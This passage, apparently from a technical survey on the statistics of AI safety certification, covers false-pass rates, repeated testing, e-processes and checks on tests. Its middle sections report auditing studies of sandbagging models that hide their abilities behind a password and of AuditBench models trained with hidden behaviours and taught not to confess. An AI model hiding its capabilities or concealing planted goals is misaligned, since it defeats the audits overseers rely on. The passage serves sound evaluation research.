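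Arawjo also shows the problem with real graders. Six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average score agreed with trained raters at a kappa of 0.66. A test on the machine scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the raters' own scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrected the error. It measures the average gap between human and machine scores on a random subset, adjusts the machine average by that gap, and includes the gap's uncertainty in the result. With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test reported a difference for 5.0% of 300 randomly drawn subsets.

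PPI usually had more power than the method of Feng and colleagues in their experiments. But PPI treats a grader as perfect if the labelled subset contains no disagreements, even though thirty agreements in a row are consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 9.5%. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per system in that case, one graded too harshly and one too leniently.

### Trying again after a failed test

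If five independent tests each have a 5% false-pass rate, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The test in the running example has a false-pass rate of 3.0%, so if five versions of a model all have p = 1%, the chance of at least one false pass is 14.0%. If the grader also misses a fifth of the failures, the chance rises to 26.7%.

A developer who fixes the model between attempts may deserve to pass on the next one, but the calculation covers the case where the fixes do not work. The simplest protection is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate across the planned attempts. With five attempts at a 1% error rate each, every version needs 459 clean prompts instead of 299. This works only if someone limits the number of attempts in advance, which is difficult for a product that may need a new certificate after every update.

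deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, compares three ways of spending an error budget over a long series of tests:

- Halving gives the first test a level of 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, so the levels never add up to more than 5%.
- Fixed reset gives every test the full 5%.
- α-investing starts with a budget, pays for each unsuccessful test out of it, and adds to it after each pass. It limits the expected number of false passes relative to the expected number of passes, not the chance of a single false pass.

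deVadoss simulated 5,000 series of 24 tests. Each test used 400 trials, a tolerance of 5% and the exact bound. Seventy per cent of the systems were acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%, and the rest failed at exactly the tolerance. deVadoss added this borderline case after the first run, because unacceptable systems with a failure rate of 8% almost never passed under any of the rules.

| Rule | Series with at least one false pass | Acceptable systems that passed |
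|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1.0% | 21.1% |
| Fixed reset | 23.1% | 93.8% |
| α-investing | 33.8% | 92.1% |

Halving controls the error but removes nearly all of the test's power. By the 15th test, a system can fail at most two of 400 trials and still pass, but an acceptable system fails eight on average.

deVadoss argues that fixed reset guarantees nothing across a series and that α-investing offers a better compromise. In this simulation, though, fixed reset did slightly better on both measures. The case for α-investing rests on series with a worse mix of systems. If all 24 systems failed at exactly the tolerance, fixed reset would have a 58% chance of at least one false pass. Under α-investing the chance would be at most 5%, because with no legitimate passes the budget shrinks and the tests become stricter. A regulator who does not know how many bad systems will apply has reason to want that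 protection, but the public should not read it as a 5% limit on ever certifying a bad one.

A company can also get around any of these rules by registering each retry as a new product with a new budget. deVadoss proposes giving the whole company one budget, which it may divide among its products as it likes.

### Looking at the results before the test ends

An evaluator who checks the results as they arrive and stops when they look good is also making repeated attempts. The earlier rule with two looks, at 299 and 473 prompts, had a false-pass rate of 7.6%. If the evaluator instead recomputes the exact upper bound after every prompt and passes the model as soon as the bound drops below 1%, a model with p = 1% passes within 1,000 prompts 11.8% of the time. With no limit on the number of prompts, such a model is certain to pass eventually.

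E-processes allow continuous checking without this inflation. An e-process is a running score that works like a gambler's wealth in a game that is fair or unfavourable whenever the null hypothesis is true. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each trial that the system will not fail. After each trial, the wealth W changes to

W · [1 − λ(X − τ)],

where X is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The stake λ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − τ), so the wealth cannot become negative, and the evaluator has to choose it before seeing the outcome. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) gives a short proof that this works. If the system fails with probability p, the factor in brackets averages 1 − λ(p − τ), which is at most 1 for an unacceptable system. The wealth therefore has no tendency to grow. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Passing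 the system when W reaches 1/α keeps the false-pass rate within α, whenever and however often the evaluator looks.

If the evaluator stakes the maximum at a tolerance of 1%, each success multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99 and a failure reduces it to zero. The wealth first exceeds 20 after 299 clean prompts, so this e-process is the exact zero-failure test. An evaluator who stakes 95% of the maximum keeps 5% of the wealth after a failure and can continue. A clean run then needs 314 prompts to pass, and a run with one failure needs 629. A model with p = 1% has a 4.8% chance of passing within 629 prompts, and at most a 5% chance however long the test runs. A model with p = 0.05% passes 85% of the time at 314 prompts and 97% of the time by 629.

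The protection adds only 15 prompts to a clean run. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), which ranks language models as results arrive, also found only a small penalty at a look planned in advance. Cruder methods need far more prompts. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 32,300 clean prompts at a tolerance of 1%.

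To retest an unchanged system, an evaluator can continue the old e-process with new prompts, and the 5% error limit then covers all the attempts. Testing a modified system requires a new e-process with its own share of the error budget. E-processes do not solve the problem of similar prompts. The proof requires the chance of failure to be at least τ on every trial given the results so far, and a success on one of ten near-copies lowers that chance for the others, possibly below τ.

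*CELEUS* (2026) measured the error rate at the moment of stopping. It uses e-processes to estimate a model's average error on a benchmark without grading every item. A smaller model predicts the results for ungraded items, and the method grades the items where that prediction seems least reliable more often, with weights that correct for the uneven sampling. In simulated data, evaluators stopped when a 95% interval was five percentage points wide:

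| Method | Intervals that missed the true value at stopping |
|---|---|
| Cer-Eval | 16.1% |
| Plain e-process | 3.0% |
| CELEUS | 2.1% |

Cer-Eval, an earlier method, groups test items using results already observed, but its theory assumes that the groups were fixed beforehand. In a simulation built to expose this weakness, its error rate was 16.1% instead of the nominal 5%. That figure counts misses on either side of the interval, so it is not a false-pass rate for a safety test.

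On three real benchmarks, CELEUS reached the same precision as the plain e-process with 54% to 62% fewer graded items. It is less suited to rare failures because part of its margin covers the difference between the benchmark and the population its items came from. Even with 68,221 items, this part alone is 0.57 percentage points on each side, over half of a 1% tolerance.

### Choosing the best version on the test data

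A developer may test many versions once each instead of testing one version many times. Suppose a team tries 20 system prompts (standing instructions to the model) on the same 350 test prompts and releases a version that had no failures on the test. If every version has a true failure rate of p = 1% and their failures are independent, there is a 45% chance that at least one passes all 350 prompts. Real versions tend to fail on some of the same prompts, which lowers this chance, but the team rarely knows by how much.

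*ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) addresses a similar search, in which researchers try many substitute datasets and keep the one that looks best. It requires them to fix the candidates and the pass criteria before opening a sealed test set, and data used for tuning cannot support the final claim. It then applies Holm's correction, a refinement of Bonferroni. With 20 candidates, the one with the strongest evidence must pass at a level of 5%/20, the next at 5%/19, and so on until one does not pass. The chance of any false pass stays within 5% however much the candidates' failures overlap. In the example with 20 system prompts, the first version to pass would need 597 clean prompts.

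Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the 5%. Suppose a filter blocks responses whose risk score is above a threshold, and the team wants the loosest threshold that is still safe. Before the test, the team lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest. It then tests each in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first that fails. An unacceptable threshold can pass only if the first unacceptable one on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. With this method, 299 clean prompts are enough. However, if a strict threshold fails by bad luck, the search ends even if looser ones would have passed.

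Any harmful response that gets through a filter at a strict threshold also gets through at a looser one, so a clean run at a loose threshold guarantees a clean run at every stricter one. Picking the loosest threshold with a clean run is therefore the same as fixed-sequence testing and needs no correction for multiple testing. System prompts can't be ordered this way, because each can prevent failures that another allows.

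The same caution applies to choosing a grader. Suppose a team compares five graders on ten known failures, and each grader really catches 80% of failures. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one grader catches all ten, and the team would probably choose that grader and record a TPR of 100%. Both Arawjo and Feng et al. tell evaluators to select and tune the grader on one set of labels and estimate its error rates on another. Arawjo applies this even to informal changes, such as rewording the grader's instructions after reading a few disagreements.

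## Trying the test on models known to be unsafe

A calculation can include only the errors that someone has thought of. A more direct check is to run the whole test on real models known to be unsafe and count how many pass. This is like a coverage study that uses real models instead of simulated data, so mistakes in the prompts, the grading, the software and the testers' judgement all affect the count.

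### A blind trial with safe and unsafe models

The organisers collect unsafe models, usually by training ordinary models to have a harmful habit. Researchers call a model trained this way a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. The organisers add some models known to be safe, give every model a code name, and hand the set to testers who did not build them. The testers run the test as they would before a release. The share of unsafe models that pass estimates the false-pass rate, and the share of safe models that pass estimates the power. The safe models are essential because a test that fails every model has no false passes but also no power.

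*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. A sandbagging model hides its abilities, so tests for dangerous capabilities underestimate them. One team built two sandbagging models and three benign ones. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

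To confirm each model's true status, the study required a sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when it received a secret password, which showed that it had the ability. A benign model could score at most five points below the model it came from, because a larger drop might mean that it was hiding an ability too. Two of the benign models also had harmless oddities, such as switching languages while reasoning, so the testers could not succeed just by spotting signs of extra training.

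| | Sandbagging models missed (of 2) | Benign models wrongly flagged (of 3) | Correct verdicts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second phase, with training | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Flagging every model | 0 | 3 | 2 |

After the first phase, the testers were confident that only one of the five models should be deployed, and that model was a sandbagger. In the second phase they caught it but lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger. Flagging every model would have matched their best result. The trial gives no useful error rate, because missing one of two sandbaggers leaves a 95% upper bound of 97.5% on the miss rate. Taylor and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their ten models, five of which came from a practice round.

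### AuditBench

Human testers cannot repeat a trial once they know the answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead, which let them run the exercise many times on 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests, and used two methods to train each into the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves that way.

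Many of these models confessed when asked, so a second round of training taught them not to. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trained them to imitate answers with the confessions removed. The other, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gives 56 models.

The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then writes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if another language model judges that any of the ten is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. These are some of the results:

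| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A helper that starts many answers and has the model finish them | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

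The training method mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then with supervised fine-tuning. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and then with KTO, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models. An evaluator who tried an auditing method only on the first kind of model would greatly overestimate how well it works.

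Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent. In two thirds of the runs where agents could ask for text completions, they never did. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat alone, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Another tool pointed towards competitive programming problems, a strong clue for a model that cheats on impossible coding tasks, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A trial therefore has to include the agent or person who uses the tool, because the false-pass rate depends on the whole procedure.

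Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, later trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. With it, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs. They give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for the best earlier tool. They also tried the add-on on the two sandbagging models from the British trial, where 33.0% of responses included a claim of some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of responses from models with other planted behaviours.

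AuditBench measures detection and does not test a nominal level, since it has no tolerance, pass mark or α. It also has no clean models, so it gives no false-alarm rate. An agent that must write ten guesses would write ten about a harmless model too.

### How many models a trial needs

If a test caught all 56 models, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/56), or 5.2%, which is slightly too high to support a limit of 5%. Supporting that limit would take 59 models without a miss, and supporting a limit of 1% would take 299. If the test missed one of the 56, the bound would rise to 8.2%.

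Even the 5.2% bound holds only if the 56 models are a random sample of the unsafe models the evaluator is worried about. In AuditBench, researchers chose the behaviours and built all 56 models from one base model. If a test tended to catch or miss all four versions of a behaviour together, the effective sample size would be closer to 14 than 56. With a sample of 14, the bound after a perfect score would be 19.3%.

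The miss rate is also an average over models, whereas α limits the false-pass rate of each unacceptable model over the datasets that the test could have drawn. A single model's miss rate can be far from the average. With ordinary chat alone, the agent missed a strong concern for animal welfare in 4 of 64 runs (6%) and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 47 of 64 (73%), while its average miss rate over all 14 behaviours was 64.5%. More runs on the same models would measure these rates more precisely, but would provide no information about models outside the set.

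A trial can refute a nominal level more easily than it can confirm one. If a 5% claim is true, it holds for every unacceptable model, however the organisers chose them. The chance that seven or more of 56 pass is then at most 2.1%, so seven passes would be strong evidence against the claim. This assumes a fresh set of prompts for each model, because one unusually easy set could let many models through together. One or two passes would not be surprising. If all 56 models had p = 1%, the exact test in the running example, which has a false-pass rate of 3.0%, would pass at least one of them about 81% of the time.

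The unsafe models' failure rates must also be close to the tolerance. A model that fails on 5% of prompts has less than one chance in a million of passing the 350-prompt test, whether the rule allows no failures or one. A trial with such models would give both rules a perfect score, although the rule that allows one failure has a false-pass rate of 13.5% at the tolerance. In a trial of 56 models that each fail on exactly 1% of prompts, that rule would pass seven or more about 64% of the time. deVadoss added borderline systems to a simulation for a similar reason.

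An evaluator could build a borderline system by sending a random 1% of requests to a model that always fails and the rest to one that never does. AuditBench's models are less suitable because nobody knows their failure rates in ordinary use. Sheshadri and colleagues measured each behaviour on 50 scenarios written to bring it out. One behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, could be common in those scenarios but very rare in conversations with ordinary users.

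### Questions with known answers in epidemiology

Epidemiologists test their methods on questions with known answers to find errors that their formulas leave out. When they compare two drugs using insurance records, the confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for doctors' tendency to give one drug to sicker patients. To check for such bias, they can use a negative control, which is a question whose true answer is "no effect". No antidepressant causes ingrown nails, so if a study finds that one antidepressant causes more of them than another, the difference comes from chance or from bias in the method.

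Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, compared 17 depression treatments on 22 health outcomes, using four American insurance databases. They added 52 negative controls. From these they made up to 156 positive controls for each pair of treatments, by inserting simulated cases until the true hazard ratio (the rate of the outcome under one treatment divided by the rate under the other) was 1.5, 2 or 4.

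The researchers ran the same analysis on the controls as on the real questions and measured how far the estimates were from the known answers. They fitted a bell curve to these errors, with a centre and width that depended on the size of the true effect, and used the curve to adjust the confidence intervals for the real questions. This adjustment, called empirical calibration, usually widens the intervals.

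The study's preprint, *A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence* (2018), compares duloxetine with sertraline as an example. Before calibration, fewer than 95% of the 95% intervals for the controls contained the true value. Afterwards, close to 95% did. The interval for stroke, one of the real questions, changed little, from 0.81–1.61 to 0.77–1.62. Among 2,570 comparisons with enough data in all four databases, the share with little disagreement between databases rose from 58% to 83%.

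Calibration sometimes changes the results very little, as in *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis*, where between 91% and 96% of the negative-control intervals contained the true value, depending on the database.

An AI evaluator could do something similar with upper confidence bounds by running the test on models with known failure rates and counting how often the bound falls below the known rate. Missed failures and near-duplicate prompts would lower the measured coverage, so the evaluator wouldn't need a formula for either.

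### When the controls do not share the bias

The main objection is that the controls may have different biases from the real question. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) describe an older framework in which a negative control is valid only if it shares its sources of bias with the real question. They contrast this with empirical calibration, which does not check each control for shared biases and relies on having enough controls to estimate how large the biases tend to be. Schuemie and colleagues assume that the bias in the real question comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls, but acknowledge that they cannot be certain of this.

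One of Schuemie and colleagues' results suggests how the assumption can fail. Five randomised trials had found that bupropion causes fewer sexual side effects than several other antidepressants. But in one insurance database, the rate of decreased libido was estimated, after calibration, to be 43% higher with bupropion than with sertraline (interval 9% to 89%). Schuemie and colleagues suggest that differences between the patients who received each drug, including in sexual behaviour, may explain this. Guidelines recommend bupropion for people who have sexual side effects on other drugs, so its users may already have had more of these problems. Controls such as ingrown nails would be unlikely to reveal that bias.

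*Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2021) used simulated patients with known treatment effects to measure how much the choice of controls matters. When the controls shared the bias of the real question, calibration raised coverage in eight of ten scenarios, by between 1 and 60 percentage points. When the controls did not share that bias, coverage rose in all four scenarios, but only by 1 to 8 points. Poor controls therefore did little harm in these simulations but left most of the error uncorrected.

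Planted faults in AI models raise the same objection, because a model deliberately trained to misbehave may differ from one that became unsafe by accident. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions. The training had damaged these models, which scored 85.7% as high as the original model on a test of chat quality and 46.7% as high on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked.

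Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a different training method, which undid much of the damage. One auditing tool, which translates a model's intermediate computations into words, tended to improve most on the models that had regained the most ability, so the damage had probably made the tool look worse than it was. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect the opposite error, because narrow training may leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that results on planted models understate how well a test works.

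Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model organism shows the behaviour only when it should, keeps its general abilities, and otherwise resembles the original model. They blend its weights with the original model's to limit unintended changes. Varying the blend also changes the strength of the behaviour, which might help evaluators make models that fail at a rate close to the tolerance.

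### Faults in the testing software

Models with known answers can also expose plain programming mistakes. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, edited the questions in five safety benchmarks to see whether two models' scores changed when they should. They found five kinds of fault in their own code and analysis, all of which produced plausible numbers:

- **Edits with no effect.** One function changed the labels on the answer options, but the scoring code built its prompts elsewhere and never used the new labels.
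- **Unread answers.** The code could read only 44% of one model's answers on one benchmark, and marked the rest wrong.
- **Wrong scoring.** One model scored 99% on a test of stereotyping, which looked like excellent fairness. The code had treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer.
- **Broken pairs.** The bootstrap resampled the original and edited questions separately, although each edited question belonged with an original.
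- **An ambiguous measure.** When one model's answers did not change with the demographic details in a question, the model might have been fair or the benchmark might have been broken.

They introduced another scoring error while fixing the first problem on the list. The new code searched the 50 most likely next words for two answer words. It usually found neither, so it defaulted to the more common answer. They noticed the error only when they looked at the underlying probabilities.

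Running the test on models already known to be safe or unsafe would reveal some of these faults. The reversed scoring would have given top marks to a strongly stereotyping model, and a blind trial would have exposed that false pass. The unread answers would have caused a known-safe model to fail. An edit with no effect could escape both checks, so someone also has to inspect the prompts the model actually receives. This evidence comes from a single project and does not show how common such faults are.

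The planted models can also have unintended bugs. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 transcripts for unintended behaviour and found that in 20.3% of them the model had continued past its answer and invented the user's reply. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training examples had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment.

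*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents cope when information changes during a task, such as the time of a clinic appointment. The researchers checked their grading software by giving it deliberately damaged records. A damaged record might show the appointment time changing before the agent had seen the original details, and the software should reject that run as invalid.

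In the first challenge, a separate model that could read the code wrote 28 cases, which stayed sealed until the software's only run. The part of the software that scores outcomes gave the expected result on all 28. The part that decides whether a run is valid did so on 24, and a replay of the original evaluator on only 10. The designers of two further challenges could not see the code:

| Who made the cases | Damaged records accepted as clean | Sound records rejected |
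|---|---|---|
| A chatbot wrote them from the rules, and the researchers built them | 0 of 26 | 0 of 10 |
| An outside AI agent wrote and built them | 12 of 39 | 3 of 16 |

The first row gives an upper bound of 10.9% on the share of damaged records that the software accepts, provided the 26 are a random sample of the damage that matters. The share in the second row is 31%, but the true figure may be lower because Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the outside agent's expected verdicts. They do not use either set to estimate a general error rate, and the gap between the two shows how much such an estimate can depend on who chooses the cases.

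## What can be learned by reusing the same test data

An evaluator who has no models with known faults and no budget for more testing can still reuse the original results. Statisticians have devised several ways to check a procedure by rearranging data it has already used. These checks cost little and find some real faults, but they find almost none after a run with no failures, and a short proof shows that no other calculation on the same results could do better.

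### Checks that need no new trials

Nobody knows the true failure rate, so each check needs a substitute for it. In repeated splitting, the evaluator divides the trials at random into two halves many times, each time computing a bound or tuning a threshold on one half and comparing it with the failure rate on the other, which serves as the substitute. Splitting is good at exposing overtuning, because a system prompt that did best on one half by luck has no such advantage on the other. It also shows that the percentile bootstrap can give too low a bound after one failure in 350 prompts. In every split, the half without the failure has an upper bound of zero, while the other half has a failure rate of 0.57%. The two halves must contain different tasks, since near-copies of a prompt on both sides make the halves agree too well.

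An evaluator can also treat the observed data as the whole population, draw new datasets from it with replacement, and rerun the entire test on each one. This shows how often the verdict changes and whether the software crashes on unusual datasets. Resampling whole tasks also shows how much grouping attempts by task widens the spread of results. But like any simulation based on a passing run, this method measures the test's power, not its false-pass rate.

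The double bootstrap estimates how well the bootstrap would work if the observed failure rate were the true one. *Calibrated Percentile Double Bootstrap For Robust Linear Regression Inference* (2015) traces the idea to Bradley Efron in 1983, and Rudolf Beran developed a general version, called prepivoting, in 1987. For an upper bound, it works as follows:

1. Draw a resample from the data.
2. Treat the resample as a dataset in its own right, draw second-level resamples from it, and compute its upper bound at some quantile, such as 95%.
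3. Record whether this bound is at or above the failure rate in the original data, which stands in for the truth.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times. The share of bounds that succeed is the estimated coverage.
5. Adjust the quantile until the estimated coverage is 95%, and use that quantile of the first-level resamples as the final bound.

*Generative Multiple-purpose Sampler for Weighted M-estimation* (2020) contrasts this with the studentized bootstrap, which uses the second level to estimate a standard error. The 2015 paper found the studentized version erratic in simulations because it divides by an unstable number. Both versions are slow. Drawing only one second-level resample each time is much faster, but it loses the main theoretical benefit, a coverage error that shrinks faster as the data grow. Prepivoting can also help with biased estimates. *Bootstrap Inference in the Presence of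 Bias* (2022) proves that it can restore a valid test even when the data are not enough to estimate the bias reliably.

The double bootstrap is unreliable when failures are rare. After one failure in 350 prompts, 37% of first-level resamples have no failures, so their bounds are zero at every quantile. The estimated coverage therefore cannot exceed 63%, which is a useful warning. After a run with no failures, the estimated coverage is 100%, because every bound is zero and so is the observed failure rate, which stands in for the true rate.

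A larger test does not solve this. With 1,000 prompts, the percentile bootstrap passes a model with up to five failures and has a false-pass rate of 6.6%. After a run with five failures, the double bootstrap estimates the coverage at 96.0%, so the verdict does not change. Under the double bootstrap, a model does not pass after one or two failures but does after zero, three, four or five, so a model with p = 1% still passes 6.4% of the time. The double bootstrap estimates coverage at the observed failure rate, but the 5% claim depends on coverage at the tolerance.

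In *A general bootstrap performance diagnostic*, Kleiner, Talwalkar and colleagues (2013) proposed checking the bootstrap against smaller real datasets. The evaluator cuts a large dataset into many separate subsamples. Each is a sample from the population, so the spread of the results across subsamples shows how much the statistic varies at that size. The evaluator then runs the bootstrap inside each subsample, compares its estimate of the spread with the spread across subsamples, and repeats this with larger subsamples. If the difference is small or shrinks as the subsamples grow, the evaluator trusts the bootstrap at the full size.

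Comparing the bootstrap's estimate of spread with the real spread across subsamples can expose a statistic for which the bootstrap does not work, such as a maximum, without anyone having to analyse the statistic. The comparison needs a lot of data, since 100 subsamples of 350 prompts take 35,000 prompts, and it assumes that the trend across subsample sizes continues up to the full size. With one failure in 350 prompts and ten subsamples of 35, the bootstrap estimates zero spread in nine of the subsamples, so the fault is obvious. With no failures, the real and estimated spreads are both zero, so the comparison shows no fault.

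A more recent check, from *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev, 2025), applies an ordinary test of normality to a set of standardised bootstrap results. After one failure in 350 prompts, the cumulative distribution of these results differs from that of a normal distribution by up to 24 percentage points. With 100 resamples, a difference of about 13 points is statistically significant, so the check would usually reject normality. After a run with no failures, the standard error is zero, so the standardised results do not exist.

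Using a diagnostic to decide whether to trust a test can change the test's error rate, because both use the same data. Cavaliere and colleagues avoid this problem in large samples by limiting the number of resamples. If the bell curve is a good approximation, the diagnostic's result then depends almost entirely on the computer's random draws rather than on the data, so the later test keeps its error rate.

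### Why no calculation can rescue a clean run

Suppose system A never fails, and system B is a copy of A except that it fails on a random 1% of prompts. An evaluator runs 50 prompts on one of them and sees no failures. System A always gives this result, and system B gives it with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. In a run with no failures, the two systems give the same answers word for word, so the evaluator can't tell them apart even by reading the transcripts closely.

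Any later check is a calculation on these results, perhaps with computer-generated random numbers. When systems A and B give the same results, the check approves them with the same probability. If it approves A with probability a, it approves B with probability at least 0.605a, because B matches A's clean results with probability 0.605. To keep wrong approvals of B within 5%, a can be at most 0.05/0.605, or 8.3%. A check that almost always approves a perfect system after 50 clean prompts will approve B at least about 60% of the time.

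By the same argument, a is at most α/(1 − τ)ⁿ for n prompts and a tolerance τ. At a 1% tolerance and a 5% level, this limit reaches 100% at 299 prompts, the same minimum as for the exact test.

The argument still holds when the outcomes are not all identical. Suppose the earlier AI agent, which does $10,000 of damage on one task in 10,000, also does between $0 and $1 of damage on each ordinary task, 50 cents on average. Its overall average is above the $1 tolerance, but a test of 350 tasks will still usually miss the large loss. When it does, the data are exactly what an agent without the rare fault would produce, so the two halves agree, the bootstrap results follow the bell curve closely, and the double bootstrap estimates coverage near 95%.

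### Checking a procedure that nobody can analyse

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, proved a related limit that applies even when failures are common. They distinguish a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. Some held-out data is enough to measure how well one model predicts. It is much harder to measure how well the algorithm does on average over all the training sets of size n it might receive, because each training set produces only one model.

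Their theorem covers every black-box check. Such a check can run the algorithm as often as it likes, on the real data, on parts of them or on invented data, but cannot analyse how the algorithm works. Let R be the algorithm's average loss, where each loss lies between fixed limits, and suppose the check should approve the algorithm only if R is below some limit L. The check must be valid without further assumptions, so for every algorithm and every source of data with R ≥ L, it approves with probability at most δ. If N independent data points are available, the probability that it approves an algorithm with R below L is then at most

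δ · [1 + (L′ − R)/(R_max − L′)]^(N/n), where L′ = L · [1 + (1/δ − 1)/N].

Here R_max is the largest average loss any model could have on these data. It must be larger than L′, and the bound is capped at 1. If losses have no upper limit, the check can never approve a good algorithm with probability above δ.

Luo and Barber do not discuss safety tests, but their theorem extends to them. A certification procedure is also an algorithm, since it takes n trials and returns a verdict. Take a system known to be unacceptable and count a loss of 1 whenever the procedure passes it. R is then the procedure's actual false-pass rate on that system, and L is the nominal level α. R_max is 1, because a procedure could pass everything. With α and δ both at 5%, and a procedure that needs 350 trials, the theorem gives these limits:

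| Trials available from the unacceptable system | Datasets of 350 | Highest chance of approving a procedure that never passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 3,500 | 10 | 8.4% |
| 10,500 | 30 | 23.4% |
| 17,500 | 50 | 65.2% |
| 20,650 | 59 | 100% |

With one dataset, the check approves a flawless procedure only slightly more often than it is allowed to approve a bad one. If the procedure's false-pass rate is 3.0% instead of zero, the limit reaches 100% only when the evaluator has about 141 datasets, or 49,500 trials.

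The proof shows where the difficulty comes from by replacing the procedure with a buggy copy that passes any system whose data contain one particular record. It also alters the system so that this record appears in about one trial in 6,500. A dataset of 350 trials then contains the record slightly more than 5% of the time, enough to push the false-pass rate over the nominal level. But about 95% of the time, the check's own 350 trials don't contain the record, and the buggy copy then behaves exactly like the original.

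This application needs two further conditions. The altered system must still be unacceptable, or passing it would not be an error. Making the special record a failed trial ensures this, because adding failures can only raise the failure rate. There must also be infinitely many possible records of failure, so that there is always one the check is unlikely to try. Transcripts of unlimited length meet this condition. Real transcripts have a maximum length, but there are still far too many possible transcripts for any computer to try them all. Luo and Barber indicate how the proof could be adapted to a check with a limited number of runs.

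Assuming that the verdict is stable helps very little, because the same bound holds as long as the assumption allows the removal of one trial to change the verdict with probability 2/n, which is 0.57% here. Clever reuse of the data does not help much either, because Luo and Barber show that a simple method already comes close to the limit. The method cuts the data into separate batches, runs the algorithm once on each, and applies an exact binomial test to the results. For a safety test, that means 59 datasets from the unacceptable system with no passes.

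The limit does not apply to a procedure that someone can analyse mathematically. For independent prompts, a short calculation gives the false-pass rate of the zero-failure rule without any data. The rule depends only on the number of failures, so it cannot have a bug triggered by one strange transcript. Even if a procedure is a black box, as long as its only input is that number, the evaluator can run it on all 351 possible counts and work out its false-pass rate exactly. This is a good reason to keep the final step of a test simple, although the grading still needs its own check.

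### A certificate that failed one check and passed another

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, ran several of these checks on the same two procedures and got conflicting answers. They wanted a language model, the judge, to do part of the work of reviewing AI agents. The judge scores each attempt at a task by how likely it is to have succeeded. Attempts that score below a threshold are rejected, meaning they count as failures without human review, and people review the rest. A rejected attempt that succeeded is an error, and the share of rejected attempts that are errors corresponds to the failure rate p. The tolerance for p is 10% or 20%. A certificate for a threshold is a claim that p is within the tolerance, and it should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

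The ordinary certificate computes a Clopper-Pearson bound for each of 40 thresholds, as if all attempts were independent. Each bound uses a level of 5%/40, or 0.125%, to allow for the number of thresholds. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the tolerance, it certifies the one that rejects the most attempts.

In one collection of small web tasks, with 512 attempts at 32 tasks, the correlation within tasks was 0.80. At a tolerance of 20%, the judge could reject 98% of attempts under the ordinary certificate. Gan and colleagues then resampled the 32 tasks with replacement 3,000 times and recomputed the error at the chosen threshold each time. The error exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the resamples, compared with a promised 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, the error exceeded the tolerance in 6.9% of resamples. For every other combination of judge and collection, this share was at most 3.2%.

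Their alternative, TASKBOOT, resamples tasks as part of the certificate itself. For each of the 40 thresholds, it draws many sets of tasks and computes the error in each. It certifies a threshold only if the 99.875% quantile of these errors is within the tolerance. The theory requires a large number of tasks, so they used simulations to test the method with as few as 20.

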